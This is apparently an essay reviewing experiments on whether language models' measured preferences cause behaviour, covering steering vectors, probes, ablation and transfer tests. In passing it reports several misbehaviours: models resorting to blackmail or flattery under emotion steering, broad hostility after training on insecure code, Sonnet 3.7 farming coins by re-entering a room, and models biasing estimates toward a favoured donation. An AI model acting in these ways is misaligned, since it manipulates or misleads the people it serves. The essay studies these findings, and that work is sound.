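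| Model | Room | Free exploration | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Favourite topics | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| Opus 4 | Criticism | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4 | Favourite topics | 56% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 4 | Criticism | 13% | 26% | 46% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Favourite topics | 26% | 27% | 19% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Criticism | 24% | 23% | 49% |

Opus 4 still read the most letters about its favourite topics in all three conditions, though its lead nearly disappeared when criticism earned more coins. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when exploring freely, but the coins reversed it. Sonnet 3.7 had stated interests but hardly acted on them even when doing so was free, so the coins had little preference to counteract.

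The costs were not a very demanding test. Models paid to enter a room, not for each letter, so 200 coins covered ten visits to the most expensive room, and a model could read several letters on each visit. Sonnet 4 did not seem to understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

The rewards are hard to interpret for a different reason. Nobody told the models what the coins were for, and in some runs they mainly collected coins. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly left and re-entered the room that contained criticism, earning an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. A model trained to raise scores might try to raise any number it is shown, so this behaviour is weak evidence that it preferred coins to interesting letters.

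Sonnet 4's average reading counts don't show whether its preference still affected its choices once it could earn coins for entering rooms. In the sessions with coins, it read an average of 2.5 letters in the room with its favourite topics, which paid 2 coins a visit, and 1.0 in the room with repetitive tasks, which paid 10. These averages include the four letters it read before the coins were introduced, and it started in the room with its favourite topics 80% of the time, so the early letters could account for the whole difference. Counting only the later letters in the public session logs should show whether the coins outweighed the preference or removed it.

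### Changing the description instead of the price

A preference can also seem to vanish when the same payoffs are presented in a different scenario. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open models play a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the pot that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything, so a player A who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

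The offers depended heavily on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 suggested giving away about 1% when advising player A. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it as a player, and about 44% when the prompt described the game from outside and then asked it to be player A. This variation makes it hard to attribute a single level of generosity to the model.

The researchers then rewrote the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's payoffs have the same structure as player A's, but offers moved towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models reached it.

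This might mean that the models' concern for fairness is fragile, or that they kept the same preference but treated the new version as a different situation. The new version removes the game, the pot and the idea of dividing something, and it turns the other player into an institution. Someone who would share a windfall with a stranger could reasonably refuse to give a bank half the value of a trade.

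The original offers may also come partly from memory. Phi 4's response justified an offer of 40% on the grounds that offers of around that size are "commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here player A loses nothing if B refuses. The model seems to have drawn on descriptions of similar experiments in its training data. Cook and colleagues think the currency version works partly because it makes models less likely to draw on that literature.

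Personas had much less effect than the change of story. The researchers assigned the models 60 fictional American personas, with details such as age, job and education. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% in any other model's. Earlier work found that a model's preferences changed a lot when it wrote as politicians with opposing values. An ordinary job and home town may imply less about how to divide money.

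Cook and colleagues also used steering, which changes a model's activations but not its prompt. They computed a control vector by taking the difference between the model's activations under a prompt that called it a "rationally optimizing" agent and under one that called it a "fair and equitable" agent. Adding this vector to the activations moved offers in the original game towards zero or towards half, depending on the vector's sign. When steered towards half at extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to share. The method was less reliable in a job-search game, where a similar vector changed how patient Phi 4 appeared to be but had no effect on Gemma 3.

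Neither the currency version nor the control vector shows whether concern for the other player has disappeared or is only outweighed by the attraction of money. To find out, a researcher could vary something that matters only to a player with that concern, such as whether the buyer is a wealthy bank or a struggling family firm. A larger discount for the family firm would mean that the concern still affects the price. If the model offers neither buyer a discount, the concern might still be there but be too weak to show, because a discount cannot go below zero. The researcher could then add a small reward for offering a discount and see whether the model accepts it more readily when the buyer is the family firm.

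## Changing the tendency inside the model

Cook and colleagues steered a model towards fairer offers by changing its activations while keeping the prompt the same. Experiments like this bear most directly on the causal view because they change the system without changing its situation.

If tendencies were only descriptions of behaviour, it would be hard to explain why changing one quantity inside the model should shift hundreds of different choices in a predictable direction. But interventions can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with how it normally works, so the strength of this evidence depends on the details of the experiments.

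### Four methods

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the list has 5,376 numbers, so we can picture it at each token as a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern across the numbers.

A probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations x for many prompts, along with the value of the quantity for each prompt, and choose weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b comes as close as possible to those values. If the formula also works on new prompts, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters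 that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + cNv,

where h is the list of activations at a token, v is a direction of length 1, N is the average length of the activations at that layer and c sets the strength. With c at 0.06, the push is 6% as long as a typical activation, and a negative c pushes the opposite way. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) uses steering to check whether features that respond reliably to the input also contribute to the output, since some might not. If a push along v changes the model's choices and an equally long push in a random direction does not, the model is sensitive to v in particular. However, v might play little part in its choices when nobody pushes.

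Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity, for example by setting a neuron to zero or erasing the component of the activations along a direction. If the behaviour disappears, it probably depended on what the researchers removed. If the behaviour continues, another part of the model may be performing the same function. Millière and Buckner add that models usually spread information over many neurons and one neuron can carry several kinds of information, so an ablation may disturb more than the researchers intended.

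In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" in one run and "The capital of Germany is" in the next. If copying one component's activations from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. Unlike activations changed by steering, the copied activations come from a real run, though combining them with the rest of the second run may still produce an unnatural state.

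An early study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, used several of these ideas on a small network that looked for cheese in mazes. The researchers found eleven sets of activations that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly control where the network went by editing these activations. The control was only partial because the network stored its goal in several places.

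### A direction that follows preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. Each model chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included real requests to chatbots, maths problems and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of a prompt containing one task, before the model answered. They call the probe's weights w the preference vector.

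On tasks not used to train it, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as maths or fiction, out of the training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

A probe could get these results just by detecting the kind of task. If a model usually prefers stories to threats, whether a task is a story predicts its choices well. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers describing its content. The second probe did worse than the first for both models, and the gap was larger on new topics. The second probe still predicted well in some tests, so the content of the tasks probably explains part of the original correlations.

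If the score changes while the task stays the same, the task's content is a less likely explanation. In one test, the researchers added "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. Tasks involving cheese got higher scores with "you adore cheese", and the model also chose them more often. Across the tasks such sentences were meant to affect, the change in score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The pattern held in both models.

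The researchers also made the prompt's likes and dislikes conflict, for instance by pairing a love of maths and a dislike of cheese with a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which should take priority, but the change in score still had a correlation of 0.88 with the change in choices. In another test, they changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, so that the character found talks about AI either fascinating or dull. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

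The most striking change came from an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They supplied an answer that carried out the request, as if the model had written it, and read the score at the end. For Gemma's default assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. With the text encoder, the harmful versions scored lower for both, by 3.23 for the default assistant and 1.01 for the evil persona.

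The words of the conversation may account for some of the change, but the encoder did not reproduce the reversal. A different persona, an AI that believes it has experiences, reduced the gap without reversing it, so adding a persona was not enough to cause the reversal. The clear reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the score after the answer. In Qwen, and in both models before the answer, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it.

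### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks in one prompt. They added the vector to the activations at the words of one task (A) and subtracted it at the words of the other (B). Across 150 pairs, each shown in both orders, the chance that Gemma chose A rose from about 1% at a steering strength of c = −0.06, which reverses the addition and subtraction, to about 99% at c = 0.06. Without steering, it would average 50%, because the researchers used each position in turn as A. The strongest steering towards A therefore added about 4.6 to the log-odds. Steering of the same strength in a random direction had no effect.

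The method worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering only one task was less effective, moving the chance of choosing it by about 50 percentage points between the two extremes. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down was enough to make Gemma reject it, but steering it up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. The value Gemma assigned to most harmless tasks may already have been too high to increase much.

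For Gemma, this is good evidence that something along this direction can cause a choice. The Qwen results show that we can't assume the same wherever a probe works well.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation for tasks on new topics | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Harmful tasks score higher under the evil persona | Yes, after the answer | No, but the gap shrinks |
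| Change in choices from c = −0.05 to c = 0.05 | 94 points | 6 points |

The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but steering hardly moved Qwen's choices, even when the push was up to forty times as strong. The test on Qwen covered only ten pairs of tasks, and the model sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer this way. So far, Qwen's preference vector predicts its choices well but has not been shown to affect them.

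### One direction for several characters

If preferences belong to the persona, each persona might have its own mechanism for them. Gilg and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma six personas: the evil one, the AI that believes it has experiences, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They then took the probe they had trained on the default assistant and applied it to each persona's activations.

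The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the probe could only detect what the assistant likes, its predictions should have had a slightly negative correlation with the evil character's utilities. The correlation was instead 0.24, which is positive but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the seven characters, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe trained on one character predicted the other's utilities better than the first character's own utilities did.

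Steering with the assistant's vector also changed every character's choices. On average, the chance of choosing the task that the steering favoured went from about 5% to about 95%. Gilg and colleagues even got the evil character to choose harmless tasks, against its instructions. This counts against the idea that the vector just makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because the evil character would then have chosen the harmful task whichever task they steered.

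These results suggest that a preference lies partly in the character and partly in the model. The character in the prompt largely determines which tasks score highly, but part of the model's mechanism for turning a high score into a choice is the same for many characters. The mechanism is not fully shared, because each probe's predictions were biased towards the character it was trained on.

The meaning of a high score is also unclear. The same probe scored true statements higher than false ones, but this reversed when the prompt told Gemma it was a compulsive liar. The direction might therefore represent something broader than liking a task, such as how well text suits the current character.

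### From a successful push to a preference

One reason to doubt that the preference vector *is* Gemma's preference is that steering may push activations to values they never reach on their own. The model's response to such values may reveal little about its normal computation, much as turning a clock's hands reveals little about how it keeps time.

A push of 6% of an activation's length may be large in a space with 5,376 dimensions. If the length were spread evenly over all of them, the part along any one direction would be about 1.4% of the total, so the push would be more than four times the typical amount. But activations are not spread evenly, and the part along the preference vector may normally be larger than 1.4%. To tell whether the push is unnatural, a researcher has to compare it with how much activations vary along that direction on ordinary prompts.

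Very strong steering damages the output. When Gilg and colleagues steered every token, a judge model rated 11% of the outputs incoherent at a strength of 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports, from informal observation, that steering works best in a model's middle layers, tends to produce chaos in early layers, and has little effect in later ones. Steering along the preference vector also changed behaviour other than task choice, so the vector is not specific to that choice.

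Gilg and colleagues found a more serious difficulty when they removed the direction instead of adding to it. If Gemma chose between tasks by comparing them along this direction, removing it should have moved the choices towards chance (50%). But the choices stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same.

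One explanation is that several directions serve the same function. The researchers found some evidence of this by removing the preference vector, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating the process. The new probes predicted utilities for new tasks almost as well as the first, but did much worse on new topics, so only the original direction seems to generalise across topics. Later layers may also have restored the missing information, or removing one direction out of thousands may be too small a change to matter.

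The preference vector is therefore enough to change Gemma's choices but apparently not necessary for them. This is consistent with the causal view, which allows a tendency to depend on more than one feature. But nobody has yet shown how much the vector contributes when the model chooses without steering.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose three tests that set a feature only to values it takes on natural inputs. In "installation", a researcher takes the feature's value from a prompt that produces the behaviour and copies it into a similar prompt that does not. In "removal", the researcher copies the value in the other direction. In "downstream rescue", the researcher changes something earlier in the model, then restores only the feature to see how much of the behaviour returns. Installation measures how sufficient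 the feature is for producing the behaviour, and the other two tests measure how much the model relies on it.

In the cheese test, the sentence "you adore cheese" raises both the score and the chance that Gemma will choose the cheese task, but it could affect each one separately. The score would then be a sign of the choice without causing it, just as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm.

Suppose the sentence adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the cheese task. The researcher keeps the sentence but resets the score to its value without the sentence. If the sentence now adds only 0.5, about three quarters of its effect depends on the direction. If it still adds 2, this preference doesn't depend on the direction, even though a strong enough push along it would change the choice. To test installation, the researcher would leave out the sentence and set the score to the higher value it had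 with the sentence. If this adds 1.5, an ordinary change in the score is enough to produce most of the effect.

The two tests can give different results. Che and Li applied them to directions that distinguish what a model knows from what it does not, in Gemma and Llama. Installing the direction had more effect than removing it in one model and less in the other. A claim that a model "uses" a direction should therefore specify the model and the test.

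Patching provides some information about the effects of activations that occur naturally in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders, then copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed the model's stated choice in about 57% of cases, so those activations already carried much of the decision. In a smaller set of prompts where the reversal rate was 84%, replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%. The activations apparently stored more than an instruction to pick the first or second option. But the researchers copied all of the activations at that point, so the result doesn't show how much of the decision lay along the preference vector.

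### A neuron that changes 17 to 15

A study of a much simpler preference shows that what can steer a model's choice may be very different from what normally causes it. A language model asked for a number between 1 and 30 can correctly give any of them, but it often has a favourite. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a single neuron in Qwen3-4B with a large influence on this choice. When they asked in new wordings for a number between 1 and 40, setting the neuron to zero raised the share of answers that were 17 from 2% to 77%.

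They then studied a prompt on which the model was nearly undecided, with a probability of about 60% for 17 and 40% for 15. Changing the neuron's activation by a fixed amount lowered the log-odds of 17 over 15 by 0.42, which made 15 the most probable answer. The same change lowered these log-odds in all 18 prompts tested, by 0.28 on average, but it changed the most probable answer only in this one. In the others, the gap between the two numbers was at least 3 in log-odds. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would have seen the neuron's influence in just one prompt.

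The edit also shows that measuring a preference with one comparison can be misleading. On the undecided prompt, it increased the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.40. Anyone who had offered the model only 17 and 23 would have concluded that the edit strengthened its preference for 17, but the edit made 17 less likely overall.

Both answers begin with 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The edit still affected the second digit through activations that the model had stored from earlier tokens. Two changes at a later layer had almost the same immediate effect on the second digit, but one eventually moved the log-odds by 0.15 and the other by 0.03. This difference nearly vanished when the researchers held parts of the last two layers fixed. The final effect of a push along a direction therefore depends on later computation.

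Huang and Liu also made the kind of swap that Che and Li recommend. They took the neuron's value from a run with a different instruction, such as a request for a uniformly random number, and put it into a run with the ordinary request. If the neuron carried the effect of the instruction, the answers should have become more like those in the other run. By their measure, the answers moved only about 1% of the way. In a related test, replacing all the activations at that layer moved the answers 42% of the way, while replacing the neuron alone moved them slightly in the wrong direction.

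These are averages, and some individual swaps had sizeable effects that partly cancelled out. Still, a neuron that can raise the share of one answer from 2% to 77% accounted for almost none of the ordinary difference between two instructions. The same could be true of the preference vector, but nobody has reported a comparable test of it.

### Information that does not control the action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, moving one square at a time. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and used its moves to estimate the value it placed on each square. They could then check whether each move made sense given its apparent beliefs and values.

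After the model reasoned in writing, its moves fitted these estimates of its values better. The probes read its position less accurately than before, so the improvement did not seem to come from representing the grid more accurately. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The estimates are rough, however. They predicted 45% of moves after reasoning, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four directions.

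The researchers then tried to change the model's move. They could use the activations near the end of a stretch of reasoning to predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations over twelve tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

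This is a weaker example of unused information than it first appears, because the probe measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model favoured. The researchers also note that other edits might have worked. Editing the written reasoning had a clearer effect. When they added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its confidence in the original was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if its confidence was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the move less than 10% of the time. Much of what controls an agent's next action may therefore be in the text it has already written.

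### Training a tendency in

Training is the other way to change a tendency inside a model. Buchanan and Foster used it to give a model a chosen attitude to risk, but they rewarded the same choices they later measured. Training can also produce tendencies that go well beyond the training examples.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues showed this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), first released in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model almost never did. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security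 class.

The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Because both models answered the same questions, the difference in their answers must come from their weights. The classroom version suggests the training taught the model something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, and not just how to write it. But training changes many weights at once, so the experiment can't show which internal feature produced the hostile answers.

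Gilg and colleagues trained a cruel character into Qwen with 1,485 examples, some of them drawn from research on emergent misalignment. The trained model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs, a large change in tendency, while its scores on two tests of general ability stayed within about a point of the original's. But the original model's preference vector no longer predicted the trained model's utilities (correlation −0.10). Training may have created a new basis for preferences instead of reversing the old one. If so, a probe built before the training would not detect the change.

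In other cases, a direction does survive training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2025) built directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They prompted a model to show each trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations. On new prompts, the position of the activations along the direction, measured before the model began its reply, predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. When training made a model more evil or sycophantic, its activations had usually moved along the matching direction, and larger moves went with larger changes in behaviour. The researchers could also predict which traits a set of training examples would strengthen before training a model on them.

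Researchers reduced unwanted traits in two ways. Subtracting a trait's direction from a trained model's activations worked, but subtracting it strongly also lowered the model's general ability. The other method was to add the direction during training and remove it afterwards. The added direction already produced the trait that the training examples called for, so training did less to build it into the weights. The finished model showed less of the trait and kept more of its ability.

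This evidence partly resolves the worry about unnatural values, because training itself moved the activations along these directions, and pushing them back reduced the trait. The trait may also depend on other features that training changed at the same time.

### Causes that fall short of character

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that researchers who find a direction that a model uses when it chooses should still hesitate to call it part of the model's character. Her main example is research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering representations of emotions changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or flattery. She accepts that these inner states cause behaviour. But she follows Aristotle in defining character as an organisation of such states that stays stable over time and across changes of circumstance.

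In her view, this requires three further things. Something must be at stake for the system itself, such as a battery that can really run out. Past events must change how it evaluates new ones, not just sit in a log it can consult. The system also needs a lasting model of itself that ties this history to its values. She takes the results on persona vectors as a sign that a persona is a setting that people can adjust, not a commitment that maintains itself.

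The causal view does not require all three of Zare's conditions. A model with no memory and nothing at stake could still have a feature that makes it choose better-paid jobs. Zare also concedes that she has argued for the conditions but not demonstrated them. But she is right that a successful push is little evidence of how long a tendency would last without one. Aristotle distinguished people who act well despite a contrary inclination from people who have no such inclination. The first group's inclination is only outweighed, and they may act on it when circumstances change.

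To test this, Zare proposes pushing a system to behave differently for some time, stopping, and seeing whether it returns to its earlier behaviour in settings that do not repeat the original prompt. A return alone would prove nothing, because any system may drift back once the push ends. Researchers would therefore compare the system with a second one that had behaved identically beforehand for a different reason, such as a prompt telling it to. If both recovered in the same way, the test would not have distinguished a lasting disposition from obedience. Even a clear difference would not show that the disposition was good, since a bad disposition can be just as stable.

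## Whether a measured preference affects other behaviour

A utility fitted to a model's choices usually predicts more choices of the same kind. If the preference is a fairly general cause of behaviour, it should also affect other kinds of behaviour. Someone who would rather fund a hospice than a golf club will probably sell more raffle tickets for the hospice, even if nobody asks her to compare the two. The descriptive view doesn't predict this, because it treats the preference as a summary of the choices.

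A transfer test measures a preference in one setting and looks for its effects in another. Finding an effect would support the view that the preference causes behaviour, but a null result is harder to interpret, because a real cause may act only in a narrow range of settings, or something else may outweigh it or switch it off.

### Writing for a preferred reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran such a test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas. In three areas, the outcomes were saving different numbers of people of various religions, people from various countries, or animals of various species. In the fourth, they were political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities with the Thurstone model and checked them against choices left out of the fitting.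 The utilities predicted 94.4% of those choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

Some of the rankings would be worrying if models acted on them. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which was from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. For example, GPT-5.4 mini might write one essay to save 60 giant pandas and another on the same topic to save one cockroach.

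Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the outcomes. More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change this result, and larger gaps in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate. The researchers also tested the models on programming problems, where the score doesn't depend on judges' opinions. The models solved 57.7% of the problems when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a dispreferred one and 57.3% when offered no reward.

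### What did change the writing

These results would mean little if the quality of the texts couldn't change, or if the judges couldn't detect a change. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made several other comparisons using the same tasks and judging procedure.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
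| Plea to make a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome against a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Both versions in that comparison offered to fund care at a children's hospital, so the models could write better than they did when offered only the hospital funding. The last row shows that offering a preferred outcome did not improve their writing.

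The plea raised the log-odds of winning by about 1.2. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the preferred outcome raised them by only about 0.14, roughly an eighth as much.

However, the plea and the role change what the user asks for, while a reward changes only what happens if the model does well. A model can follow an instruction to try harder even if no incentive can motivate it. The harmful outcomes are more like a reward, since they also change what happens if the model wins. When winning led to a harmful outcome, the models wrote shorter essays, abstracts and reports, and the judges liked the texts less.

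But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and compared them with a prompt that mentioned no sponsor. They removed outright refusals before the analysis, but the weaker writing could still be a mild form of refusal, so it doesn't show that the models' own rankings affect their effort.

### Donation advice and task performance

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that preferences predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. They had five unnamed frontier models rank possible recipients of donations, in pairs and in a single list. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

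In new conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. Every model's advice followed its earlier ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the earlier ranking came from a similar question, about which recipient had "the most positive impact on the world". A model that answers that question consistently will give a donor matching advice, whether or not it wants the recipient to get the money.

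The models also refused to give advice more often when the recipients ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This is better evidence of transfer, since nobody had asked the models to express a view by refusing. But training that made the models wary of controversial recipients could explain both the low rankings and the refusals.

Slama and colleagues tested performance with yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named recipient if the model answered correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they ranked higher, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. A second set of questions gave the same pattern. Even the clearest effect was tiny, with accuracy rising from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred.

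The model with the opposite pattern is hard to explain if preferences motivate good work. Perhaps a recipient's name affects accuracy in some other way, for instance by distracting the model. On longer tasks with tools, including hacking challenges, no model did significantly better for preferred recipients. But these tests covered only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

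### Persistence and biased answers

A later study, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects in other models. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to send bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They separately asked each model how much it would like a donation to go to that recipient. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

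Repeated attempts are a kind of effort, and the task didn't ask the models to compare recipients. But the experiment was exploratory, and caution could explain part of the result. A model might give up sooner on a payment that looks suspicious and give the recipient a low rating for the same reason.

In the same study, models rated 100 leisure activities and were then told to choose at random between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's choices correlated with its ratings at 0.82, which fell to 0.14 when it could use a coin-flipping tool. Its preferences may have affected the choices it made without the tool, but its ratings of what would be good for the user predicted those choices almost as well (0.80).

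The consequences of an answer can also change what a model says when the user asks only for accuracy. Betley and colleagues had models estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the promise, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from this bias instead of measuring them beforehand, so the experiment is not a full transfer test.

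### Four readings of the null result

One explanation of Zhou and Ackerman's result is that the preferences are only patterns in answers to choice questions. A model asked which outcome is better would draw on what it has learned about such comparisons, and its answer would have no bearing on how it does other tasks. This explanation fits all of their findings, including the controls, because pleas, roles and harmful causes can affect a model's writing without involving its ranking of outcomes. The explanation fits the bitcoin experiment less well, though that experiment used different models.

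A preference could also be a real disposition with a narrow trigger, such as having to choose between options. That would explain why preferences affected donation advice and perhaps the "random" choices of activities, but not the quality of an essay. The controls can't rule this out, since they all measured quality. Abels and colleagues found that preferences fitted to test answers wrongly predicted outcomes even in the last round of the games, when the models had no later moves to plan for. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff. If preferences have a trigger, it may therefore be narrower than choice in general.

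The third possibility is that a trained habit of always working well outweighs the preference. Slama and colleagues suggest something similar, since developers train models heavily to be helpful. But an outweighed preference should still have some effect, and the experiment found at most a small one. The models also had room to improve, since the plea made their work better. A better version of this explanation is that the habit stops the preference from affecting the work at all, so a model works to its usual standard whatever the reward. That standard can drop, as it did when the outcomes were harmful, but perhaps only when a separate aversion to harm is involved.

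Finally, the models may not have believed that the reward was real. Their only evidence for it was the prompt, and even a model that believed in it might doubt that a slightly better essay would win. The effort plea doesn't test this, because a model can follow it without believing in the sponsor. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against disbelief, since the models didn't ignore everything they were told about the prize. But a model could react to a harmful cause without believing the prize was real, just as a person might refuse to write for a repugnant cause even in a game. In the giraffe experiment, most models recognised the promised donation as an attempt to manipulate them, and many still gave biased estimates.

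The narrow trigger seems to me the best explanation for the models that Slama and colleagues tested. For Zhou and Ackerman's seven models, it is not clearly better than the view that the preferences are only patterns in answers. The bitcoin experiment suggests that the right explanation may differ from model to model.

### An experiment to separate them

Suppose a researcher measures a model's preferences between charities, then runs it as an agent that earns real donations for them. Before the test, the agent completes several jobs and can check in the charities' public records that the money arrived. It also sees that better work earns larger donations.

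She then runs three tests for which the four explanations predict different results. In the first, the agent has two equally difficult jobs for different charities and time for only one, and nobody asks which charity it prefers. In the second, it has one job, and she compares the quality of its work for a preferred and a dispreferred charity. The third repeats the second, but the prompt says that a rough draft is perfectly acceptable.

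| Explanation | Preference affects which job it picks | Preference affects quality | Preference affects quality when a rough draft will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a pattern in answers | No | No | No |
| Narrow trigger (selecting between options) | Yes | No | No |
| Habit of good work switches it off | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disbelief in the reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results would support disbelief as the explanation only if the effect on quality also disappeared when the agent couldn't check the payments. Otherwise, the preference may affect quality in this model. Quality tests need to be large, because detecting a true win rate of 53% with 80% reliability takes about 2,200 comparisons, excluding ties.

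A researcher could also add Gilg and colleagues' preference vector to Gemma's activations at the words describing a charity, then check whether the quality of Gemma's work changes. If only its choice of job changes, the vector would look more like part of a mechanism for selecting options than a general source of motivation.

### The comparison with people

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that people's broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, while an intention to do a specific thing predicts that behaviour much better. By analogy, whether a model says it would work harder for one charity than another might predict its effort better than which charity it says it prefers.

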